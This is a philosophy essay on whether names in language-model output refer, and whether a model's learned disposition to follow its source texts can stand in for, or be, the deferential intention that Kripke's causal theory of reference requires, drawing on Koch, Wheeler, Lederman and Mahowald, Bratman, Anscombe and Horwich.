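Koch replies that this reintroduces intentions. Austin wrote that the speaker must utter words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, and Koch, like several other philosophers, takes this to require an intention. A fluent English speaker who coughs and happens to make a noise like "go" has not said "go". Koch also uses John Searle's example of an American soldier, captured by Italian troops in the Second World War, who recites a line of German poetry he doesn't understand so that they will take him for a German. Koch says the soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends to produce a German sentence. If models have no intentions,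 they can't perform phatic acts.

Here Koch holds Green to a stricter standard than he holds himself. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of an intention to follow other speakers. Green could say that it also takes the place of an intention to speak English. The cough is also a poor parallel, because the woman's knowledge of English played no part in producing the noise, whereas a model's training on English affects every word it produces.

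His other objection is more serious. Suppose an English speaker makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and it happens to be the name of someone she has never heard of and has no causal connection to. Her grammar may be perfect, but she hasn't referred to that person. The same problem arises for the model trained on texts in which somebody swapped "Cicero" and "Catiline". It is just as grammatical as the original model, so grammar can't explain why the orator is called "Cicero" in one model's output and "Catiline" in the other's. Green can answer that a name's meaning in the language explains this. But the two models learned slightly different languages, and only their training texts determine which language each model uses. His account therefore needs the causal connection that Koch started from.

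### Renaming in a conversation

Koch claims that a model cannot depart from its sources. If this means that a model never uses a name differently from its training texts, it is false. When a user writes that she keeps an aardvark called Napoleon and asks what he should eat, the model recommends ants and termites. It uses "Napoleon" for the animal for the rest of the conversation, although the name usually stood for the Emperor in its training texts.

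Koch could reply by drawing on a note he wrote for another purpose. He remarks there that a chatbot might borrow a name from a user's message, and that the reference would then stay within that chat, because most models do not add users' messages to their training data. On this view, the user named the aardvark and the model picked up the name from her. The model is like a friend of Kripke's pet owner. A friend who asks whether Napoleon has eaten his termites is following the owner, and nobody would say he was departing from established usage. So the conversation shows a model following a nearer source than its training texts.

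The readiness to follow a nearer source may come from training. Many stories and letters introduce a pet or a child with a famous name, and the writer then usually keeps using the name for that pet or child. A model that predicts these passages well will do the same.

In ordinary use, models also take names from text in their input. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for a camp that his children could attend on two odd days. GPT-5 suggested almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. If it found these camps by searching the web, their names came from pages in its input, and some of those names may never have appeared in its training texts.

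Koch's view is harder to defend when the new use has no source. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight" as someone who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although the task required a name that nobody had used for him before. In a second example, a model must draw a picture with keyboard characters, name its parts, and describe the picture using those names.

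Suppose the model names one part of its picture "Napoleon". The user asked for names but didn't choose this one, and no earlier text uses it for that part of the picture. The model learned the name from people who were talking about the Emperor and has given it to something else, as Kripke's pet owner did. Koch can't rule this out, since he allows that a model could introduce a name with a description, and nothing prevents it from choosing a name already in use.

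Koch could say that the model has introduced a second name with the same spelling. That seems right, but the same seems true of the pet owner. Something must then determine whether each use of "Napoleon" belongs to the new name or the old one. Kripke would say that people's intentions determine this for them. Models wouldn't need a substitute for those intentions if they couldn't rename things, but they can, so Koch's appeal to their inability fails.

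A learned disposition may do better. If one deleted the user's introduction of her aardvark, Napoleon, the model's advice about termites would disappear, while its answer about the Battle of Waterloo would hardly change. The two uses of "Napoleon" depend on different sources, and would even if the model had no intentions. This could also hold within a single message, such as one saying that Napoleon refused his supper while the user was reading about Napoleon's retreat from Moscow. A model keeps the two uses apart if what it writes about the supper varies with what she has said about her pet, and what it writes about the retreat varies with the histories in its training texts. Experiments are needed to show how reliably models do this, and how far they follow redefinitions in general.

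To meet the aardvark case, the substitute for the intention has to be a tendency to use each occurrence of a name as the relevant source uses it, with the context selecting the source, rather than a fixed tie to the training texts. The context doesn't always select a source. Green considers a model trained on texts about both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate. A mention of the four causes or of Jackie Onassis would settle which one a sentence is about. Where nothing settles it, Green accepts that there may be no fact of the matter, and he compares this to people who speak ambiguously without noticing. The sceptics Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that resolving such ambiguities often takes a specific intention.

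### Designers, training or disposition

Koch attributes the continuity to what developers built the model to do, to its design architecture, and to its training. These need not occur together. The developers' purpose is a fact about people, the training is an event in the model's past, and the disposition that training produces remains in the finished model.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that a model's names can refer, but he denies that the model joins any causal chain. In his view, training uses texts only as data about sequences of words. He compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, where it makes no difference that Kant was expressing a thought. He holds that the model's sentences have meaning because its designers made it to produce true and relevant ones. In the same way, a thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees gives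 the temperature without intending anything.

Wheeler's best example is a bank that sends automatic messages to "Samuel". Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account, yet each message refers to only one of them, even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler attributes this to the general intentions of the bank's programmers and staff, but those intentions are the same for the father's messages and the son's. Each message refers to one man rather than the other because it resulted from a form that he filled in. A model's designers likewise have only a general purpose. If anything connects "Cicero" in the model's output with the orator in one sentence and the spy in another, it must be something more specific, such as the texts the model learned from.

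The comparison with counting is also weaker than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a photocopier may respond to features of the ink on a page, and that this is irrelevant to whether its copies contain meaningful words. A copied page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare. How a machine processes text at the lowest level therefore doesn't show what its output inherits. Counting occurrences of "and" yields a number, whereas training yields a system that uses the words and would have used them differently if the texts had been different.

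Wheeler cites ChatGPT's answers to his questions as evidence about how models work, though he knows that it can't inspect itself and is repeating public documentation. The answers he prints describe next-token prediction well enough, but they don't settle the dispute about causal chains. One answer describes the model's representation of "Botticelli" as inheriting its shape from the community's use of the name, and presents this as a version of the causal chain.

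Wheeler's position has another consequence that he doesn't discuss. He thinks that a model treats names more or less as descriptions, much as Searle thought that people do. Kripke's Gödel case then applies to the model. If Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt in a model's output but to Gödel in a textbook, even in the same sentence. The designers presumably want the name to refer to the same man in both, but it is hard to see how their wanting this could make it do so.

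Lederman and Mahowald argue that reference doesn't require a designer's purpose. If the wind blew a page about Shakespeare into a malfunctioning photocopier, the accidental copies would still refer to him. They also imagine two teams that build the same language model, one to measure how probable various sentences are and the other to make a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. A purpose isn't sufficient either, because a team with the best intentions may botch the training and end up with a program that prints random letters.

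Lederman and Mahowald call the reference of a copied word derivative, because it depends on a word that somebody wrote. They first consider a very simple language model that picks words at random from its corpus and copies them out. Each "Shakespeare" it produced would refer to the poet, but any sentence the copied words formed would be a fluke and would mean nothing. A modern model does better because its output depends on whether its source texts are intelligible, so if it were trained on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. This is why they think that even its new sentences can have derivative meaning.

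Like the covariation condition, their test concerns how the output would have differed if the texts had been different. But intelligibility can't fix the reference of a name, because exchanging "Cicero" and "Catiline" throughout a corpus leaves its sentences just as intelligible. Sceptics press a more general version of this problem, in which every word of English is reinterpreted. The reference of each name must therefore come from copying, and here the comparison with a photocopier is weakest. A photocopy has one original, but when a model writes "George Smith", its output depends on many occurrences of the name in texts about different men, and it hasn't copied any one of them. To find out which man the name refers to, one has to ask which of those texts this particular use depends on, as with the two Napoleons.

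Jessica Pepp looks for reference in the language instead. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, summarizes Pepp (2025), *Reference without intentions in large language models*, as concluding that intentions are the wrong place to look for reference. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two approaches to meaning. On a "subjectivist" approach, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, while on a "consumerist" approach they get it from the language, whatever the speaker believes or intends. She thinks that human language has both kinds of meaning and that a model's output has only the second.

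Stone and Stojnić reach a similar conclusion from existing theories of human language. They hold that social conventions give words their meaning, and that people too can use words that don't match what they have in mind. On this view, chatbots can produce meaningful sentences without having minds, though these sentences may be false. For example, when a writer asked ChatGPT about her essays, it gave her quotations she had never written. Her complaint about them makes sense only if the chatbot's words were about her essays.

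On either view, the language already gives a model's words their meaning, so the model doesn't need a substitute for intention to do that. But something must still make its output part of the language. A machine that prints random letters isn't using English when it happens to print "Barack Obama", and the obvious difference is that a language model learned from English texts. Many people are also called George Smith, and the language doesn't determine which of them a given sentence is about. A learned disposition could help with both problems, even if Pepp is right that intentions are irrelevant.

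The remaining candidates to replace the intention are the training and the disposition it produces. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that an appeal to the history of words, such as Koch's, doesn't explain what inside the model allows inherited reference to guide its behaviour. The objection is sound if the history alone is supposed to secure reference. Suppose developers train a model on human texts and then overwrite its weights with random numbers. The model still has the same past, but if it now prints "Cicero", it does so by chance, and the name doesn't refer to anyone.

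The opposite case shows that a model's present behaviour isn't enough either. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and accidentally produced an exact duplicate of him. Wheeler adapts the story to a language model that comes into existence by chance, with the same weights as a trained one. It would write the same sentences about Cicero as the trained model, but its usage wouldn't track anything. It didn't learn from a source, so it would have produced those sentences whatever people had written. Wheeler and Davidson would both deny that such sentences were true of anyone.

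On a view based on a learned disposition, reference therefore requires that the finished model have the disposition and that it acquired the disposition through training on other speakers' use. The designers' purpose explains why anyone ran the training, but reference doesn't depend on it.

Such a view also need not require continuing correction. Reynolds distinguishes between constraints that a model inherits from past correction and live routes by which it could detect and repair a new error. A model with fixed weights and no outside sources has only the inherited constraints, but these are enough for Koch's purposes. Martha could learn the name "Barack Obama", return to her isolated life, and never again meet anybody who could correct her, and she would still be talking about Obama when she used the name.

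## The view that the learned disposition is itself a simple intention

When Martha tells her neighbour that Barack Obama was not born in the United States, most people would say that she means to talk about Obama, even if she never thinks about how anyone else uses the name. Meaning to do so can't involve very much. She picked up the name from someone, she uses it as he did, and she would probably stop if she found out that she had misheard it. A language model's use of the name has some of the same causes and effects. According to the identity thesis, a model with a rich enough tracking disposition therefore has a deferential intention, though a simple one. Koch's assumption that models intend nothing would then be false, and models' words could meet Kripke's condition without a substitute for the intention.

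### How little the intention requires

The thesis is more plausible if the intention is simple. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that it must be. In their example, Luke knows of the mathematician Peano only from a sentence that wrongly credits him with Gödel's theorem. Like Martha, Luke can still refer to the man he has heard about, so they reject a "thick" version of the condition, on which his word would refer to whoever fits his substantive beliefs. On a thinner version, a speaker only has to intend the word to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to.

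Even the thin version could be too demanding, since it might require Luke to think that he is using "Peano" for whoever the name refers to in his speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen reject this requirement because many people who refer successfully never think about reference or speech communities. They instead require only an implicit representation of oneself as part of a speech community and an intention to conform to the word's history there. A child could have both without being able to say anything coherent about them.

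Mandelkern and Linzen call the intention to defer "lightweight" but not trivial. Luke has it, but ants that happen to trace "Peano" in the sand do not. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it. Someone might argue that intending requires consciousness, an understanding of other minds, a representation of oneself or goals of one's own, and that models lack these. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against requiring more of models than of children.

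They also mention that people readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup. This is weak evidence, because people also say that a test "found" something, and Stone and Stojnić, borrowing a phrase from Searle, treat such talk as metaphorical.

This simple intention involves both conforming to others' usage and representing oneself, and a learned disposition to follow source usage more clearly includes the first than the second. In a two-year-old, representing oneself may amount to little more than expecting other people to understand "dog" and being puzzled when they don't. But a bare tendency to match a body of text doesn't include even this, so anyone who holds that the disposition is itself the intention has to find such a representation elsewhere in the model or explain why it isn't necessary.

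### What makes a state an intention

The usual argument for the identity thesis starts from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or an intention because of its role, whatever it consists of. A device that catches mice is a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring or glue. A woman who decides to go to work may then intend to catch the eight o'clock train. Her intention leads her to set an alarm and, once she believes that the bus is late, to call a taxi. For a functionalist, any state with enough of these causes and effects is the intention, whether it is in a brain or a computer.

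*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how researchers could apply this to language models. They would list the functions that common sense assigns to beliefs, desires and intentions, look for an internal state that performs exactly one of these sets of functions, and classify the state accordingly. The paper expresses doubt that they can do this by looking inside a model without first studying how it behaves.

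Kripke's examples already supply much of the list for deference. A speaker acquires the state by picking up a name from particular people, and it keeps her later uses in line with theirs even when she changes her mind about the bearer. It is missing or overridden when she gives the name to an aardvark. If a tracking disposition does all this and nothing else belongs to the role, the disposition is a deferential intention. Most of the disagreement is about what else belongs to the role.

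Dispositionalists define attitudes by what a person is inclined to do. In the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's version, a person has an attitude if her dispositions to act, feel and infer match closely enough the profile that people associate with it. Someone who intends to follow her friends' use of "Cicero" will call the orator by that name. If they tell her that Cicero went into exile, she will infer that the man she calls "Cicero" went into exile, and she may feel embarrassed if she learns she has confused him with someone else. A model can match much of this profile, though perhaps not the embarrassment. Because the match need only be close enough, there may be no definite answer about whether a given model has the intention.

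Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson held interpretationism, a view on which even less depends on what is inside a system. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such explanations by how accurate their predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances the predictions cover, and how easy they are to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy but predicts nothing new, because nobody can independently specify when the apple has this desire. Saying that a woman buys coffee because she wants some also predicts that she will stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow.

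Lederman and Mahowald think that models may pass this test. If a user writes that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for some facts about Lu, a model might reply that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. The model's weights and training explain the reply, but nobody could easily predict it from them. The reply is much easier to predict from the hypothesis that the model believes Lu to be a professor of French history. They also return to "Marion Starlight", the name GPT-4 invented for Robespierre. On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention, so a model with intentions could introduce a name in the ordinary way. They count this as some evidence that models have attitudes. But they admit that anyone who doubts that GPT-4 had such an intention may also doubt that the name refers, so the evidence can't be strong.

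Lederman has since defended a version of this view, called "objective interpretationism", with Simon Goldstein, who summarizes it in a comment on the blog pauldfr. On this view, beliefs and desires exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology. Whether plates belong to that theory depends on whether they help explain the geological data. A model's beliefs would then be real beliefs, even if its internal states had none of the structure that some philosophers expect. The comparison answers the charge that interpretationists believe only in "as if" minds, but it also makes the identity thesis depend on whether a deferential intention improves the explanation of what a model does.

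### Bratman's profile

In the best-known account of what intentions do, Michael Bratman (1987) treats them as parts of plans. These plans are usually partial, and people fill them in as the time to act approaches. Desires and intentions both motivate people, but only intentions commit them to acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes his description of intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", which people tend to keep without reconsidering and reason from when working out how to do what they intend.

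Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, adds that a rational person's intentions must be consistent, meaning that they fit together into a plan the person could carry out if their beliefs were true. Someone who knows they can't both play basketball and finish a paper today can want to do both without being irrational, but they can't rationally intend to do both.

The table compares a tracking disposition with this profile, and also with what an ordinary speaker has when she borrows a name.

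| What an intention does | Tracking disposition in a model | Deference in an ordinary speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Settles what to do and controls conduct | Controls which name appears, but settles no open question | The same, unless she has considered renaming |
| Resists reconsideration | Persists in the weights, but may give way to the prompt | Persists for years, but gives way to evidence of a mistake |
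| Guides reasoning about means | Not by itself | Occasionally, when she is unsure whom a name refers to |
| Rules out incompatible options | Not in the probabilities, but often in the text that follows | Yes, if she notices the conflict |

The persistence of the weights is little evidence that the disposition is an intention. A stone keeps its shape for centuries without resisting reconsideration, because it has nothing to reconsider. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) discusses a similar worry about belief. Grace Helton has argued that nobody believes something they are unable to give up in response to evidence, and the worry is that a finished model can't give anything up because its weights no longer change. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model does respond to evidence within a conversation.

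That reply also helps with intentions, but a model can be too responsive to what users say. A model can sensibly go along with a user who introduces an aardvark called Napoleon, but someone who intended to follow English usage would object if she said that "Paris" is the usual English name for the capital of Italy. A model that accepted both remarks equally readily would have a disposition to agree with the user rather than an intention to follow other speakers.

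Intentions also give people problems to solve. *The Stability of Intentions* explains that a person who intends an end must work out the means, and that her existing intentions act as a "filter of admissibility" on the options she considers. Suppose a woman intends to write to the George Smith her friend mentioned and finds three people of that name in the directory. Her intention gives her a reason to ask her friend which one he meant. Training on next-token prediction doesn't by itself give a model such a reason, because a model that can't tell the three men apart predicts best by weighting each according to how often he is mentioned.

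A model with tools may come closer to having such an intention. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to extend a program in which "account" sometimes means a customer and sometimes a login. Before using the word, the agent may search the files to see how the other programmers use it, then follow their usage. The agent seems to search in order to match that usage. The aim of producing a working program could also explain the search, but that doesn't count against the agent's having the intention, because people also have further reasons for using words as others do, chiefly that they want to be understood.

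The demand for consistency is the hardest for a tracking disposition to meet. Suppose that, given the context, a model is 60% likely to continue a sentence as one about Cicero the orator and 40% likely to continue it as one about the German spy. These two tendencies can coexist without any fault, as conflicting desires can, whereas an intention to talk about the orator would exclude the spy. But once the model has written that Cicero addressed the Senate, the next sentence is very unlikely to be about the spy, so the text can produce a commitment that the earlier probabilities lacked.

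A model's internal representations may also settle which sense an ambiguous word has in a particular use. Mandelkern and Linzen consider the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi" and cite a study in which the language model BERT's representations of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. If a model's representation of "kiwi" lies in the cluster for the bird, the model has in some sense excluded the fruit. But Bratman's demand for consistency applies to everything a person intends, not just to a single use of a word.

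An ordinary speaker's deference doesn't fit the profile well either. Bratman thought we should begin with intentions for the future, such as an intention to start the car later today. Martha has no plan for using "Barack Obama" and has never had to choose whom to use it for. She has something more like a general practice, and she will reason about it only if something goes wrong. So it would be unfair to reject the identity thesis merely because a model doesn't plan its reference. It would be fairer to compare the model's behavior with what Martha would do if something did go wrong, for example if she met a second man called Barack Obama.

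Bratman's own theory also suggests why a separate deferential intention is so hard to find in her. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. There is a reward for hitting either target, but he knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. He hits the first through skill, and so hits it intentionally. If this required an intention to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying just as hard to hit that one. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he couldn't fulfil together, although his strategy was reasonable. Bratman concludes that a person who does something intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily the thing done.

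Martha could likewise follow the conspiracy theorist's usage intentionally while intending only to tell her neighbour about a scandal. A model's corresponding intention would be to answer the user's question, and its tracking disposition would help determine how it answered. The disposition would then be part of an intentional action without being an intention. Unless the model can intend to answer a question, though, this doesn't help show that it meets Kripke's condition.

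Some of Bratman's critics avoid this result by using a broader notion of intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one alternative is that an intention is any desire that guides action, and that other considerations can outweigh the requirement of consistency. This standard would be easier for a tracking disposition to meet, but the disposition would still have to be a desire, and many things guide their own output without desiring anything.

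### Photocopiers and word counts

Critics can object that the identity thesis makes intentions far too common. If someone swaps "Cicero" and "Catiline" in a text, a photocopier's copies of it will change to match. The output of a language model that picks words from the text at random, in proportion to their frequency, will too. But neither machine intends to follow anyone's usage.

A word-frequency model, unlike a photocopier, can correct itself. Suppose a model has counted 90 occurrences of "Cicero" and 10 of "Tully", an old English name for him, and someone tampers with the table so that it records 60 and 40. If the next 900 occurrences have the original proportions, the model will add 810 to the first figure and 90 to the second. The share of "Cicero" will rise from 60% to 87%, and it will keep approaching 90% as the model counts more. The model therefore has both parts of a tracking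 disposition, since its usage varies with that of its sources and departures from their usage shrink. So the disposition in its barest form can't be an intention.

Interpretationists can reply with an example from Lederman and Mahowald: ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules for transforming what users typed. A description of those rules predicts ELIZA's behaviour, including its mistakes, better than the beliefs a user might attribute to it. It is also fairly easy to see why a word-frequency model produces a particular word. Saying that the model wants to write like its sources doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its table, much as saying that an apple wants to fall doesn't help us predict its fall.

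This reply excludes the right machines, but it excludes the word-frequency model partly because people understand how that model works, which has little to do with deference. It also creates a difficulty for large models, because "the model uses names as its source texts do" is as easy to apply as "the model intends to use names as its source texts do" and makes the same predictions in ordinary cases. An interpretationist who wants to attribute the intention should look for behaviour that the simpler description would not predict.

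If a learned disposition is an intention, it is natural to expect flexible correction, because people who intend an end can usually reach it by more than one route. A woman who has mistaken the two Ciceros for one man may learn otherwise from a friend or an encyclopedia, or she may notice that her Cicero would have had to live for two thousand years. In each case she will separate the two men. The word-frequency model can recover from the tampering only by counting more words. Paul Horwich's account of deference gives an even larger role to readiness to accept correction.

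A deferential speaker also responds to evidence about usage, which is different from encountering more usage. Suppose a local newspaper publishes a hundred articles that call the new mayor by her sister's name, then prints a two-line correction. A reader will change the name she uses at once, but a word-frequency model will barely change, because the correction adds only a few words to the counts from a hundred articles.

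This kind of sensitivity separates deferring from imitating. A disposition to match source texts could at most be an intention to write as they do, whereas Kripke's condition concerns what a name refers to. If the Gödel fraud came to light, someone who only imitated logic textbooks would continue to write that Gödel proved the theorem, while someone who deferred to logicians would keep using the name but stop making that claim. If a model did the latter after reading about the fraud, that would be much better evidence of a deferential intention than any number of sentences resembling its training texts.

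A third requirement is that an intention must combine with the agent's other mental states. Suppose a man intends to call his neighbours' aardvark whatever they call it, and he comes to believe that they have renamed it "Wellington". He will start calling it "Wellington", even though he has never heard them use the name, because of his intention and his new belief together. A photocopier doesn't meet this requirement because it has no beliefs.

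Flexibility and integration apply to intentions of every kind, including the intention to catch a train, and sensitivity to evidence about usage follows from what this particular intention is about. Defenders of the identity thesis therefore need not have chosen these requirements just to admit language models and exclude office equipment. A toddler who accepts that the animal she called a dog is a fox already meets all three to some extent. Because the requirements come in degrees, there are borderline cases. A spelling checker that uses both a dictionary and the user's own list of names corrects words in two ways, and it would be odd to insist that such a program begins to intend something at a precise point.

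The requirement of integration is a more serious problem for the identity thesis. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, explained belief and desire in terms of each other. For him, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. If intentions also depend on other attitudes, a tracking disposition can be a deferential intention only in a model that also has beliefs and goals.

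### Whether models have beliefs and goals

Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations about what it does, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and infer what other mental states it must have by assuming that mental states come in networks. Integration would then be no obstacle, because a model that can answer a question already has a whole network of attitudes. But a sceptic will say that ChatGPT answers questions only in the sense that a railway timetable does, and so will reject the observations the argument starts from.

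Goldstein and Levinstein begin instead with existing theories of the mind and ask whether models satisfy them. They find strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world, but they think it remains open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They don't think it matters much that a model may act only by producing text, since they can imagine a person whose whole life consists of written messages and see no reason why that person should lack beliefs and desires.

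Coding agents are their best evidence of goals. Such an agent may divide a task into smaller ones, list the steps, follow them, run tests and change its approach when something fails. We naturally describe this in terms of beliefs about the program, a desire to meet the user's request and an intention to follow the current plan. But they also point out that users set the agents' goals, that an agent may begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, and that post-training may have produced a patchwork of competing tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires.

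It hardly matters for deference if a model's goal comes from outside, because people who borrow names also get their standard of correct use from somebody else. Nor does a speaker need to remember the day she learned a name. A patchwork of tendencies is more of a problem. Goldstein and Levinstein say that potentially the most serious threat is that small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. If a model used "George Smith" for the teacher's neighbour when a question began with "please" and for a stranger when it didn't, there would be no point in saying that it intended to follow the teacher. If only the style of its answers varied, and the name always referred to the same man, the instability would do little harm to the identity thesis.

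Goldstein and Levinstein consider the response that each conversation produces a different agent. The agent that writes poetry on Monday and the one that plays chess on Tuesday would have different goals, and neither need be unstable. In his comment, Goldstein says that he and Lederman also attribute beliefs and desires to individual agents, roughly one per conversation. Dung and Thormann (2026), who classify the ways researchers describe models as playing roles, leave open whether mental states would belong to a model, a running copy of it or a single thread of conversation.

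The learned disposition is in the model's weights, which all its conversations share, but on Goldstein and Lederman's view the agent exists only for one conversation. That agent never learned the name "Aristotle", because training ended before it existed. If Kripke's condition requires an intention at the moment of learning, the agent could meet it only for names it picked up during the conversation, such as the name of a user's aardvark. For "Aristotle", someone who holds that the disposition is itself an intention would need to find the intention in the agent's use of the name, or say that the agent starts out with it, much as a person wakes up with the intentions she had the night before.

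*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical about attributing intentions to models. It finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. The paper also discusses Grindrod's use of a theory by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which words can be about things because they perform their functions by means of a mapping to the world. It observes that even if a model's words meet this condition, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. The observation is correct, so a successful account of what a model's words mean would not by itself prove the identity thesis.

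*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) follows Searle's account of intentionality, the property that mental states have of being about something. On this account, a structure that represents an object has intentionality only if the object is also present to a subject in some way, for instance as threatening or desirable. If that is right, a state's causes and effects are not enough to make it an intention. This is an objection to functionalism in general, and further experiments on how models use names won't resolve it. The paper also ties moral responsibility to reasons, commitments and the capacity to attribute actions to oneself. These are plausible requirements for blaming someone, but small children refer to things long before they meet those requirements.

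Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, likewise deny that models could plausibly have the intentions that literal meaning requires. Stone and Stojnić think that a model's words have meaning without such intentions, and they object to philosophers who revise the notion of intention to show that they do. The objection is unfair to functionalists, who did not weaken the notion for the sake of chatbots. Dennett published his interpretive account in 1971, decades before the first large language models.

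### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe offered a different account of intention, which the identity thesis can't satisfy by adding more causes and effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she held that someone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it and knows why, even if she is only doing it for its own sake or for no particular reason. She doesn't learn this by watching herself. Anscombe called this practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands", meaning that it is part of what makes the action the action it is.

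Adults usually know what they are doing when they use a name. If someone asks Martha why she keeps saying "Barack Obama", she can answer that she is telling her neighbour about him. A model asked why it called a Roman orator "Cicero" may well also have an answer, that this was the man's name. But people often answer such questions this way in writing, so the model could have learned to produce the explanation separately from learning to use the name.

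One could test this by altering a model's weights so that it wrote "Catiline" when discussing Cicero, and then asking it why. If it replied that this was the man's name, its explanation would just fit whatever it had written. A person who says "Catiline" by mistake will typically say that she meant Cicero. A model that did the same would have something closer to the knowledge Anscombe had in mind, though it might also have checked its answer against what it had learned about Roman history, as an observer could.

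Applied strictly, however, her standard also implies that people may not always meet Kripke's condition. A person can know what she is doing under one description but not another. Martha knows that she is talking about Obama, but she may never have thought of herself as using a name with the same reference as the person she heard it from. On Devitt's account, she need not even know that she borrowed the name. She would then intend to talk about Obama without having the intention that Kripke described.

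Many philosophers deny that acting for a reason always requires such knowledge, and those who accept the requirement may allow that the knowledge isn't conscious. Anscombe's account still accurately describes something that adults have when they speak and that a tracking disposition doesn't provide. It is less convincing as a condition on reference. A two-year-old who points and says "Rex" has named the dog, even if she can only repeat "Rex" when someone asks her why she said it.

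## The view that deferring is being ready to accept correction

In 1979, the American philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a man who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only the joints. Most people in the man's position would admit that they were wrong rather than insist that they use the word in their own way. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, take his readiness to accept the correction as a sign that he had wanted to use the word in the standard medical sense all along. He need not have thought about the word before the doctor corrected him.

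On one view, deference in human speakers consists in being ready to accept correction. Pollock (2019), in *Conceptual Engineering and Semantic Deference*, describes semantic deference as accepting correction from people one considers more expert when they correct how one applies a word. If deference is nothing more than this, it is already a disposition in people, and a language model would need only a disposition of the same kind, not a replacement for some other kind of state.

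The correction has to be about the word. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis defers to the doctor about his knee rather than the meaning of a word. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patient who repeats it says something false but still meaningful, as Moldovan (2016) points out in *Deference and Stereotypes*. Similarly, a model that changes the date it gives for Cicero's exile when a user corrects it has accepted a correction about Cicero. This is weak evidence that it would accept a correction about whom "Cicero" names.

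### Horwich's three conditions

The philosopher Paul Horwich needed an account of deference because he held that a word's meaning depends on its use. On his theory, the meaning is the regularity that best explains how people use the word, and this regularity concerns which sentences they accept in which circumstances. For example, people accept that a bachelor is an unmarried man, and this, together with what else they know, explains why they accept other sentences about bachelors. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech accepts very different sentences about elms than a botanist does, yet Horwich agreed that the two typically mean the same thing by "elm".

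Devitt quotes Horwich's solution from *Meaning* (1998), which sets three conditions. There must be acknowledged experts whose use of the word follows the regularity. The individual must be disposed to defer to them, which Horwich explains as a disposition "to accept correction by them". The individual's own use must also conform to the regularity at least to some extent.

Moldovan discusses a case of Burge's that shows why partial conformity is needed. A generally competent English speaker thinks that "orangutan" is the word for a fruit drink. He might gladly accept correction, but it would be misleading to report him as saying that he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. A trained model easily meets the partial conformity condition for common words, because training fits its usage to its source texts.

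It is harder to say whether a model is ready to accept correction. Training corrects a model whether or not it is ready, so any readiness has to show in how the trained model responds to input. If a user quotes a medical dictionary and the model stops applying "arthritis" to thighs, it has accepted a correction for that conversation. But to count as deferring to experts, it would also have to resist a mistaken correction from a user who quoted no source.

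### What a speaker would say with an expert present

Horwich admitted that he had not explained exactly what deference is. Antonio Rauti later tried to explain it for words such as "zinc" and "felony". He calls his account modal, meaning that it is about what would happen in other circumstances. Use theories tie a word's meaning to how a speaker is disposed to use it when other things are equal. Rauti proposes that, for a deferential speaker, what counts is how she would use the word when people with the relevant knowledge are available and she can take account of what they say. In those circumstances, Burge's patient would not apply "arthritis" to his thigh, so his word has its medical meaning even if he never sees a doctor. Rauti accepts that the meaning of such words for most people depends entirely on what they would say, because they rarely have an expert with them.

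This view suits language models in one way, since it doesn't require their weights to change. One could put a chemist's account of zinc in the prompt and see how the model then uses the word. But the model might follow a prankster's account just as readily, so whether its word means zinc or something else depends on which of these prompts count.

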